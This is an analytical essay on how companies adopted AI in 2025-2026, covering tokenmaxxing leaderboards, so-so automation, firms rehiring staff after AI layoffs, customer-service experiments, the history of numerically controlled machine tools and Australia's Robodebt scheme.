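In the spring of 2026, some of the largest American technology companies treated heavy AI use as a sign of a good employee. Staff responded with tokenmaxxing, using as many tokens as possible to look productive. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. OpenAI had a leaderboard for its employees. A Meta employee built one called "Claudeonomics", which tracked the company's more than 85,000 staff and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the top user on Meta's leaderboard averaged 281 billion tokens over 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals.

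The employee took the Meta leaderboard down in April, two days after the press reported on it, because data from it had leaked. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, was still enthusiastic about heavy use. He said the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. Even if that is true, an average engineer might not gain as much from using as many tokens.

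Amazon set a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their token use on leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. In May the Financial Times reported that Amazon staff were running AI on trivial tasks to raise their scores. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that Amazon had told staff the scores would not count in performance reviews, but that several suspected managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

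Amazon soon shut the leaderboard down, officially because it had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, also told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," and acknowledged that the leaderboard had created extra costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

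Other companies had similar trouble with their bills. Uber had used up its entire 2026 token budget by May, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were all capping employees' use by mid-June. Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain said in July that token costs at many large clients had been doubling almost every other month. Wang gave the example of 20,000 developers at $200 a month each, which adds up to $4 million a month that no manager had planned for. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) describes companies looking for ways to send easy queries to cheaper models.

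On October 27 Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers. The company's position is that the outcome matters most, whichever tools people use (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Amazon still expects AI to be "at the center of software engineering practice", according to the guidance quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), managers may treat token use as a useful signal, but making it a target may add cost or complexity.

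### Who paid for the waste

This episode supports part of the critics' case. Employees of very capable technology companies used AI for its own sake because they thought their employers wanted them to. Some of those employers also had a financial interest in AI looking popular. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and the rising value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic accounted for nearly half of Amazon's recently reported profit.

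But the companies reversed course within a few months, much faster than New York dropped its chatbot. One likely reason is that they paid for the waste themselves and could see the amount on a bill, whereas the chatbot's mistakes harmed people outside City Hall.

However, a bill is a crude guide to whether AI works. It shows how many tokens a company used but not which were useful, so a spending cap can stop good uses along with bad ones. It also leaves out the time that colleagues spend repairing workslop, AI-made work that looks finished but isn't. At the medical-device company, the waste was largely employees' time. Their complaints reached headquarters, but more than a third of the branches kept the old target for the rest of the year.

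Usage mandates outlasted the leaderboards. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some workplaces still required staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms. The article, which Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes at length, relies largely on the Stanford researcher Arvind Karunakaran. According to his research, mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but employees later tend to feel devalued and find ways to comply without thinking.

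Karunakaran and two colleagues interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT company. They also spent nearly two years observing two similar divisions of the law firm, which had the same AI tool for drafting documents. One manager presented it to paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had long wanted to do but had no time for. According to Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?*, paralegals in the second division used the tool 58 percent more and extended it to legal research and case analysis. That division also received training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned and time to experiment, so the manager's approach may not explain the whole difference. The comparison did not test the effect of a token quota.

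The best argument for pushing staff to use AI is that many people won't change how they work otherwise. The analyst Gil Luria made this point to Roytburg while calling Amazon's incentives unhealthy. The jump in first use at the medical-device company and the results of the teacher-booking experiment support his point.

### When staff use AI too little

Employees who know they are being watched can also use AI less than they should. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories (*Barriers to AI Adoption*, 2025). They gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. They knew that 30 percent of them would be invited back at double the pay, based on a personnel specialist's ratings. They also knew that the specialist had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same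 task with the same AI help.

In the control group, the specialist saw only how accurate each freelancer had been. These freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases, and 79.1 percent of their final answers were correct. Freelancers whose specialist could also see how often they switched did so in only 26.2 percent of cases, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4 percent. They spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but these were no more accurate. Telling them that the specialist knew about their strong track records did not help.

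The freelancers worried that relying on AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement, and they had some reason to. Almog later asked returning freelancers to rate one another, and tied their pay to the accuracy of the person they were eventually paired with. The raters still penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. Supervisors may have a similar bias. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. Employees who had not used AI had a 68 percent chance of being trusted, compared with 24 percent for those who had.

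Sorting images is a narrow task, and an Amazon programmer probably feels less embarrassed about using AI than these freelancers did. But such reluctance makes low voluntary use hard to interpret. Only 14.8 percent of staff at the medical-device company tried the assistant in its first month, and the others may have thought it was useless, worried about how using it would look, or not got round to it.

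A mandate might reduce the embarrassment of using AI, because using it reveals little about any one person when everyone has to. Neither Almog nor Gong and colleagues tested this. Almog's control group suggests a simpler remedy, which is to show evaluators how good the work is but not how much AI went into it.

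## Why a worse service can still pay the firm that provides it

Tokenmaxxing faded quickly at companies that had to pay for the tokens. A company has less reason to stop using AI when the drawbacks fall on its customers, for example when they spend twenty minutes with a chatbot that cannot solve their problem. The company can save money even if the machine does the job worse than the person it replaced.

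### So-so automation

In 2019 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo described two opposing effects of automation on the demand for workers. When a machine takes over a task, employers need fewer people to do it, which is the displacement effect. But the machine also lowers costs, so firms can cut prices and sell more, and customers have money left to spend elsewhere. This raises demand for the work that people still do, which is the productivity effect. Automation is "so-so" when it is good enough to replace workers but too weak to raise productivity much, so it displaces people without creating much new demand for them.

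A simple approximation gives the size of the gain:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks automated × average cost saving on those tasks

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates AI's effect on a whole economy by multiplying the share of work AI takes over by the saving on that work. The same calculation works for a single firm. Suppose a company pays $10 when a person handles a customer's case and $9 when AI does, and it gives 40 percent of its cases to AI. Saving 10 percent on 40 percent of cases lowers the average cost by 4 percent, to $9.60, but the staff lose 40 percent of their work. To restore all of that work while AI still handles 40 percent of cases, the company would need two-thirds more cases, and a 4 percent price cut is very unlikely to attract that many.

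If AI handled the same cases for $1 each, the average cost would fall by 36 percent. The displacement would be just as large, but the company could cut its prices enough to grow substantially, and its customers would have much more to spend on other things. Mediocre AI can therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI. Acemoglu fears widespread so-so automation more than AI taking over everyone's job, according to Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025).

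So far the example counts only what the company pays. Suppose each case that AI handles also costs the customer $3 in lost time. Averaged over all cases, the company gains 40 cents (0.4 × $1) and its customers lose $1.20 (0.4 × $3), so the two together lose 80 cents. Even if the company passed on all its savings through lower prices, customers would still be 80 cents worse off. Displaced workers also lose, unless they quickly find jobs that pay as well.

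The conclusion depends heavily on the $3. If customers lost only 50 cents per automated case, everyone together would gain 20 cents, and many people would accept a slightly worse service at a lower price. If AI instead saved each of those customers a wait worth $1, the combined gain would be 80 cents. The company's accounts would show the same 40 cents in all of these scenarios.

### Why customers don't always leave

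Competition should hurt a company that wastes its customers' time. In the example, a rival that kept its human staff would have to charge up to 40 cents more per case but would save customers $1.20 worth of time. The company may also lose future business. AI saves it only $1 a case, so if it forgoes $50 in profit whenever a customer leaves, it loses money on AI once more than one automated case in 50 drives someone away.

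A provider can keep saving money by offering a worse service if too few people leave to cancel out the saving. Someone claiming welfare has only one benefits office to deal with, and a borrower may be tied to a lender for years. People who can choose a provider may be unable to judge its service in advance. They can easily compare the prices of two phone contracts, but they find out how bad the helpline is months later, when something breaks.

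Losses can also come long after the saving, as when a carmaker misses a fault. Ford had come to rely increasingly on automated quality systems. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years to find faults before parts reached the factory floor. Charles Poon, a vice president, admitted that the company had wrongly believed it could introduce AI, feed it the design requirements and get good results. The chief executive, Jim Farley, put the savings on warranty and recall costs at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Ford had a strong reason to correct the mistake because it pays for repairs under warranty, but Farley's figure doesn't include the time drivers lose when their cars need repair.

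Shops and airlines get no warranty claims for the time their customers lose. Acemoglu's usual examples of so-so technology are the self-checkout and the automated phone menu, which cut a firm's costs slightly by leaving part of the work to the customer. The examples are plausible, but in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* Acemoglu gives no figure for the time lost, and a shopper with three items may well get out faster through the self-checkout.

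MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu also cites Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. The machines caused delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted that the plan had been a mistake. Tesla had misjudged its own interests, since it suffered the delays itself. Self-checkout is different because it can annoy shoppers for decades and still be a sound investment for the shop.

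### Doctorow's salesman

In *AI can't do your job* (2025), a post on his blog Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow argues that AI cannot do a worker's job, but a salesman can persuade the boss to fire the worker and install AI anyway. This argument covers both kinds of mistake. The post responds to the Trump administration's use of AI tools while it was cutting the federal workforce.

Doctorow illustrates the danger with two hospitals. One buys AI to give its radiologists a second opinion. When the AI and the radiologist disagree about a scan, the radiologist looks again, so the hospital spends more money and makes fewer mistakes. Doctorow calls this radiologist a centaur, a human head on a machine's tireless body. The other hospital fires all its radiologists but one, who has to check the AI's judgements as fast as it produces them. He calls this person a reverse centaur, because the human now assists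 the machine. The remaining radiologist cannot stay alert through a long shift and, in his view, is there mainly to take the blame.

The same software could serve both hospitals, and Doctorow argues that how an employer uses it matters more than how it works. But the post doesn't name a hospital that has reduced its radiologists to one. Doctorow bases his prediction that hospitals will do this on what he thinks AI's investors need in order to get their money back.

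In a later passage, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Doctorow says AI companies promise those investors that a boss will replace a worker with AI, keep half of the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. In the earlier example, AI would then handle a case for $5 instead of $10. Everyone together would be worse off only if customers lost more than $5 on each automated case. If AI did the job properly at that price, it would be far better than so-so automation, although the worker would still lose the salary.

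Doctorow replies that AI won't do the job properly. If its failures hurt the boss, the salesman has cheated the boss, who has every reason to notice and hire people again. If they hurt patients or customers instead, the boss has made a good deal and will keep the machine. Doctorow's 2025 post describes a boss whom the salesman has conned, but his argument is stronger when the boss profits, because it doesn't need the boss to stay fooled for years. In June 2026 he put less weight on quality, saying in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* that what matters is "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to".

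### What investors and staff make of AI layoffs

Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger are among the companies that announced AI-related job cuts in 2026, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts ...* (Bussewitz, 2026). Some companies made such cuts because they thought AI had made the jobs redundant. Others did so to free up money for AI, and in those cases AI may not have taken over the work.

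The business researcher Mark Ma and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years, along with thousands of financial reports and millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. As companies announced AI investments more often, they also announced more AI-related job cuts, Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). Share prices barely moved on average when companies announced the cuts, although shares in some companies, such as the payments firm Block, jumped.

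The Glassdoor reviews were much more negative about AI than they were overall, and companies whose staff felt better about AI tended to be more productive. Ma concludes that layoffs defeat their own purpose, because employees who fear for their jobs get less out of the technology. This may be right, but the study is correlational. A company that is doing well can afford good tools and training, and its staff may like AI for that reason. A struggling company may cut jobs, blame AI and have unhappy employees without any of these causing its low productivity.

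The pay-software company Syndio shows how Ma's explanation could work in practice. It laid off some of its staff in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era, and its chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, expected the rest to stay because jobs were scarce. But some of the people it most wanted to keep resigned over the following months, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026). In August Syndio reopened positions and rehired a labour economist it had laid off in May, though the AI itself may have worked well.

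Ma's finding on share prices weakens the idea that executives announce AI layoffs for an easy reward from investors. It is compatible with so-so automation, since a very small saving would barely change what a company is worth. It could also mean that investors had already expected the cuts.

CNBC followed 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading Lower* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors dislike such cuts, because if each share had an even chance of falling, 13 or more of the 23 would have fallen about a third of the time.

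### Klarna's partial retreat

Customer service is a good test of the argument because companies have tried hard to automate it and customers notice when it is bad. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve profits by $40 million that year, according to Huxiu.

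At that volume, $40 million is about $1.50 per conversation, or four and a half minutes of a customer's time valued at $20 an hour. If the assistant wasted more time than that on average, customers lost more than Klarna gained. But Klarna also said the assistant was much faster than its human agents, so many customers may have been better off.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. The change was small, though critics often cite it as proof that AI had failed. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents at the time. Outside customer service, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson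 called the company "very much still AI-first". *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski later clarified that he was not abandoning AI in customer service.

Klarna kept several thousand human customer service agents available throughout, as heise online's *After AI offensive* points out. Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, tested Klarna's AI assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and soon passed him on to a person. He called it underwhelming, and Ivanova concludes that it was more limited than bad.

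Siemiatkowski's admission that Klarna had put cost ahead of quality fits the critics' account of the decision. What Klarna did next fits better with the view that firms keep AI where it proves to work. About 15 months after its announcement, the company kept the AI for the cases it could handle and made it easier to reach a person. It probably had a reason to care about quality because shoppers can choose another way to pay.

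### A union corrects a bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course much faster, under pressure from its staff. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because a new AI voice bot was answering customers' calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching staff. But union members said calls were increasing, managers were offering overtime and team leaders had to answer phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

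The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On August 21, 2025, the bank reversed the 45 cuts tied to the bot and apologised. A spokesperson said the bank had not "adequately" considered "all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The staff could keep their jobs, move within the bank or take redundancy pay.

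The rise in calls shows that the bank could not yet spare the staff, though it doesn't prove that the bot was bad, because calls might have risen even more without it. The bank paid for the overtime itself. The people answering the phones knew what was happening and had a union to speak for them, while customers who gave up on the bot and hung up had no one to do so. Call-centre workers without a union might have lost their jobs before anyone checked the numbers.

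The bank kept pursuing AI, and in July 2026 it was planning to extend an AI agent that directs customers to the right kind of support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that in November the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and to moving work abroad.

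### How many employers hire people back

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are among many firms that have brought people back after replacing workers with AI, but nobody knows how many there are. In October 2026, the employment-testing company SHL published a survey of 2,036 employed adults, about half American and half British. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that nearly 20 percent of the American workers whom AI replaced were asked to return. SmarterArticles gives the figure as 19.1 percent of all the survey's American respondents, including those who had never lost a job to AI.

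That second version can't be right for the country as a whole. The United States has roughly 160 million employed people, so it would mean employers had replaced about 30 million of them with AI and then invited them back. Bussewitz puts the number of people affected by AI layoffs in the tens of thousands. If Hong's version is correct, about four in five replaced workers had not been invited back. The survey also reached only people who had jobs, so it left out anyone still unemployed after a layoff.

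Surveys of employers suggest that reversals are common among firms that made such cuts. In February 2026 Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find new careers, surveyed 600 human-resources staff who had taken part in layoffs. Huxiu reports that among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 35.6 percent had since refilled more than half of those jobs, and another 32.7 percent had refilled between a quarter and a half. The staffing firm Robert Half found that 32 percent of companies that had cut roles because of AI later restored the same or similar ones. Careerminds and Robert Half both earn money when companies worry about their staffing, and SHL sells tests for assessing staff, so their surveys are better evidence that reversals happen than of how often they happen.

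When an employer corrects a mistake about what AI can do by refilling a job, the worker may still not recover what they lost. Huxiu describes someone who was laid off because of AI and rehired six weeks later at 40 percent less pay. Klarna was trying what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", in which freelance agents choose their own hours.

### AI that helps human agents

Companies can also keep their customer-service staff and give them AI. In a 2025 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a chatbot that suggested replies to support agents while they talked to customers. The agents became 15 percent more productive, and the less experienced ones gained as much as 30 percent, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The company introduced the tool in 2020 and 2021, well before ChatGPT, so current models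 could plausibly help more.

In the worked example, an agent who uses AI to handle 15 percent more cases for the same pay costs about $8.70 per case, not counting the price of the tool. That is less than the $9 the company pays for AI alone, and the lower cost applies to every case. The average cost would fall by up to 13 percent instead of 4, and customers would still talk to a person. But if the number of cases stayed the same, the company would also need 13 percent fewer hours of work, so an agent who uses the tool could keep their job while a colleague lost theirs.

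AI assistance doesn't help all workers equally. The same review describes an experiment in which 40 telephone sales agents worked with or without a custom-built chatbot. The more skilled agents reported greater motivation and freedom, but the less skilled reported stress and lower morale. So the same system can make some of a company's workers centaurs and leave others feeling rather like reverse centaurs.

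Customers' needs also vary. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 service agents and more than 250,000 conversations. AI assistance sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but it did badly when the company had already failed the customer once.

### AI that talks to customers itself

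The Chinese retailer Alibaba went further and let an AI agent run conversations under human supervision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026) analysed a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the AI on standardised problems and handled the other chats themselves, while the 345 workers in the control group handled all their chats themselves. The experiment tested AI on the easiest part of the job, since the standardised problems made up less than 10 percent of all chats.

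On those chats the AI shortened conversations but substantially lowered customers' ratings. It had little effect on how many people contacted Taobao again about the same problem within a week. Customers therefore seem to have got their problems solved faster and about as often as before, but to have liked the experience less. That loss looks different from the $3 of lost time in the example. The ratings are an imperfect guide, because customers rated only 17 percent of chats.

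Much depended on what prompted a worker to take over. When the monitoring software found that the AI could not solve a problem, a worker could step in without any loss of quality, but when it flagged a customer as frustrated, the worker often arrived too late. Workers also put less effort into helping these customers, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Alibaba's pay scheme may have contributed, because it gave workers a quality bonus for the chats they always handled themselves but seems to have paid for the standardised ones by number alone.

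Doctorow would recognise these workers, who have to help customers the AI has already annoyed. But they also had less routine work, so they concentrated better on their other chats. Overall, service became faster and its quality changed little. The results might be worse if AI handled most of the chats, because a supervisor would have far more angry customers and fewer other conversations to improve. The AI is also much better now than in August 2024. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, which left almost no time to study the results first.

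A company that fully automates a conversation can still do it well, especially when doing it badly would hurt the company. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI agents that conducted job interviews by voice. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive than other hires. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more information relevant to hiring. Applicants have little choice about who interviews them, but the firm still has a reason to interview them well because it suffers when it hires the wrong person.

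For many callers, voice AI replaces a phone menu rather than a human agent, so it can be worse than a good agent and still clearly improve the service. *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* studied a large telecommunications company that made this change. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, such a system can reduce complaints, but callers ask for a human more often when it fails to understand them.

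## Whether the harms of AI help to drive its use

People often treat different claims as one because they all link the spread of AI to the harm it does. One claim is that a company may save money by wasting its customers' time, even if it doesn't want to waste it. Some critics suspect employers of worse motives, while others describe problems that nobody chose.

The intention claim is that buyers want the harm itself, for example because staff who are easy to replace cannot bargain for higher pay. The indifference claim is that buyers could foresee the harm but go ahead because it falls on others. The feedback claim is that AI creates problems that people then buy more AI to handle.

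To tell the claims apart, suppose the harm disappeared and the tool otherwise stayed the same. Buyers who wanted the harm would lose interest, while indifferent buyers would want the tool as much as before. If the feedback claim is right, other people would have less reason to buy AI, because they would no longer have the problem that AI had caused.

A buyer who passed over a harmless tool that did the job as well or better would be evidence of intention. Buyers who ignored warnings and bore little of the loss would be evidence of indifference. Evidence of feedback would have to show both that AI made a problem worse and that the organisations facing it responded by buying AI.

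### Two ways to automate a machine shop

The best-known case for intention comes from the history of machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. *Forces of Production*, Noble's 1984 history of their automation, compares two methods that American engineers developed after the Second World War.

In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a device recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape back repeated the movements and produced more parts. In numerical control, a programmer worked out every movement from the engineering drawing and put the instructions on tape. The programmer could do this in an office, so managers could take planning away from the shop floor.

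General Electric (GE) demonstrated a record-playback system accurate to a thousandth of an inch in 1947. Workers at its plant in Schenectady, New York, had won a bitter strike the year before, and the company was trying to regain control over the pace of work. GE stopped promoting record-playback after accepting a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment in 1949. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, later recalled that record-playback left control of the machine with the machinist. Numerical control gave it to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?"

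The US Air Force paid for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop numerical control, and then for aircraft manufacturers to start using it. It wanted parts with shapes that no machinist could cut by hand. In 1954 and 1955, two economists compared the costs of MIT's machine with estimates from ordinary machine shops. Numerical control cost more for the vast majority of the jobs, and a senior member of the laboratory worried that readers would think it uneconomic. The final report said that programming was expensive but still called the method "now competitive with conventional manufacturing methods".

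Noble uses this history to attack the idea of proof in use. Noble writes that many people believe a new technology has to pass through three filters: engineers select the soundest designs, businesses reject those that don't pay, and businesses that chose badly lose out in the market. In Noble's account, none of these filters worked for numerical control, because the engineers were enthusiasts, the economists were guessing, and the Air Force created the market.

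### What Noble's critics found missing

Noble's own account includes other reasons why record-playback failed. The method introduced small errors in both recording and playback, and it could not make the most complex aircraft parts. GE showed customers an unfinished system and offered it only to machine-tool builders, although the shops that used their machines might have wanted it. Noble replies that machinists could already do more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs, so the limits of human skill hardly mattered outside aircraft manufacture.

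Record-playback would not have saved most machinists' jobs either. Its designers hoped that recordings of a few outstanding machinists would let companies hire cheaper operators for the rest of the work. The two methods differed mainly in how much power they left to the skilled workers who remained.

Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, grants that Noble documents managers' wish to reduce workers' skill, but objects that Noble does not show this wish mattered more than the machines' performance. A manager might have welcomed the extra control over workers but bought numerically controlled machines for other reasons. The two motives are also hard to separate. Bethlehem Steel complained to GE that machine operators were deciding how many steel rolls to finish in a day. It wanted an automatic machine that would let managers decide, so that they could increase output.

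Most academic reviewers praised the book, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal Technology and Culture. But the labour historian David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control of the shop floor, found the book dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted. The historian Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble had neglected chronology and economic explanations of innovation.

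B. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool business, disagreed too. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, Kuttner wrote that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and claimed that small workshops had about 90 percent of the machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, replied by citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the machines. Still, Fallows was not persuaded by Noble's suggestion that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skills.

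In *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, the economists Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) agree with Noble that the first of these machines were too expensive for most companies. The early users were mostly aircraft manufacturers, whose government contracts covered their costs. The machines spread widely only in the 1970s, after Japanese companies had designed cheaper ones and microprocessors had made them more flexible. Industries more exposed to the new machines between 1970 and 2010 produced more per worker, employed fewer production workers and paid out a smaller share of their income as wages. Union members largely escaped the job losses.

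So Noble was right that numerical control was not first adopted to save money, and the market took about 20 years to produce a cheap version. But the Japanese companies were also selling numerical control, and it spread to buyers without air force funding. By then, higher productivity was reason enough to buy it, regardless of how managers felt about machinists.

Little comparable evidence exists about why companies buy AI today. A company that replaces staff may want to weaken the bargaining position of those who remain, or it may just want a lower wage bill. In the call-centre example in the previous section, an agent with AI cost less per case than AI alone, leaving aside the price of the tool. A company that knew this and still replaced its agents with AI would seem to want something other than savings, but one would still have to rule out that it had misjudged the costs, as Ford and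 Commonwealth Bank did.

### Decisions that nobody can change

Indifference is easier to show, because a buyer can be indifferent without having any plan. A firm that uses so-so automation only has to leave its customers' lost time out of its calculations. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, Davies describes how organisations make this easy by creating accountability sinks, arrangements in which nobody has to answer for a decision. When an airline bumps a passenger from a flight, for example, the employee at the gate cannot change the rule, and whoever wrote it never meets the passenger. Davies's "fundamental law of accountability", which *Accountability sinks* quotes, is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

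The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for a failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the organisation behind it. Doctorow's last remaining radiologist would be in that position.

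Australia's Robodebt scheme is among the best-documented cases of indifference in a public service. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. The system did simple arithmetic and did not use AI in the current sense. Payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office recorded only annual income. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

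Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, which the system averaged to A$1,000 a fortnight. They then appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. The government asked such people to explain the difference, and many had to look for payslips that were several years old. If they could not produce the payslips, the government claimed the money back.

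The government's own lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might not comply with the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, which were not public, and kept using the method against other people. It stopped in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in court. In 2021 a federal judge found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission in 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

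Ministers wanted savings and would have been at least as happy if every debt had been real, so Robodebt shows indifference to false debts rather than a wish to create them. The people who received the demands had no other welfare agency to turn to, just as the passengers whom New York's scanners stopped had no other subway. Frontline staff dealt with the recipients' anger and distress, and some warned their managers that the debts were wrong. The royal commission held ministers and senior officials responsible, whereas Elish's idea would predict that the staff took the blame.

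Better technology would not have prevented this. The annual figure does not show when a person earned the money, so even an excellent language model could not have worked out their fortnightly income from it. AI might help by reading payslips quickly and accurately, but officials would first have to decide that the payslips were worth collecting.

### McQuillan's case against balance

McQuillan (2023), in *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, argues that AI spreads this kind of indifference. The essay borrows the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of "institutional thoughtlessness", an inability to question instructions or reflect on their consequences. McQuillan expects AI to fit easily into the cruelty that bureaucracies already practise and to extend it to more people. When an agency relies on an algorithm to judge a welfare claimant, for example, the claimant's own account counts for less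 than the prediction.

McQuillan also thinks writers should stop balancing AI's harms against its potential for good, because the harms have been shown and the benefits are "still speculative". The essay's examples of harm include badly paid data workers and the carbon emissions from training models. These harms are real, but calling the benefits speculative was too strong even in June 2023. Two months earlier, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had published the first version of their study of customer-service agents, who became measurably more productive with AI. The evidence of benefits has grown since.

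McQuillan argues that AI's "real product" is insecurity, because people fear for their jobs or depend on an automated decision for their benefits. AI may well cause insecurity, but the word "product" suggests intention, and the essay offers no evidence that buyers want people to feel insecure. Buyers may not even profit from it. In Mark Ma's correlational study, companies whose staff felt worse about AI tended to be less productive.

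### Job applications written and read by AI

Under the feedback claim, AI can spread without anyone being cruel or careless. This could happen in hiring. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work, there are 100 vacancies, and each person sends 10 applications. Each employer receives 100 applications, which take five hours to read at three minutes each. A typical applicant has about a 10 percent chance of getting a job.

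Now suppose AI can write a tailored application in seconds, and everyone sends 50. Each employer receives 500 applications and needs 25 hours to read them. There are still 100 jobs, so the typical applicant's chance is still about 10 percent. But someone who still sends only 10 now has a 2 percent chance, which is a good reason to use AI too. An employer who cannot spare 25 hours has a good reason to buy software that sorts the applications.

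Actual hiring figures fit this pattern. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that job applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 percent in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute. LinkedIn said in January 2026 that applicants per open job in the United States had doubled since spring 2022. Of the recruiters it surveyed, 93 percent planned to use AI more during 2026.

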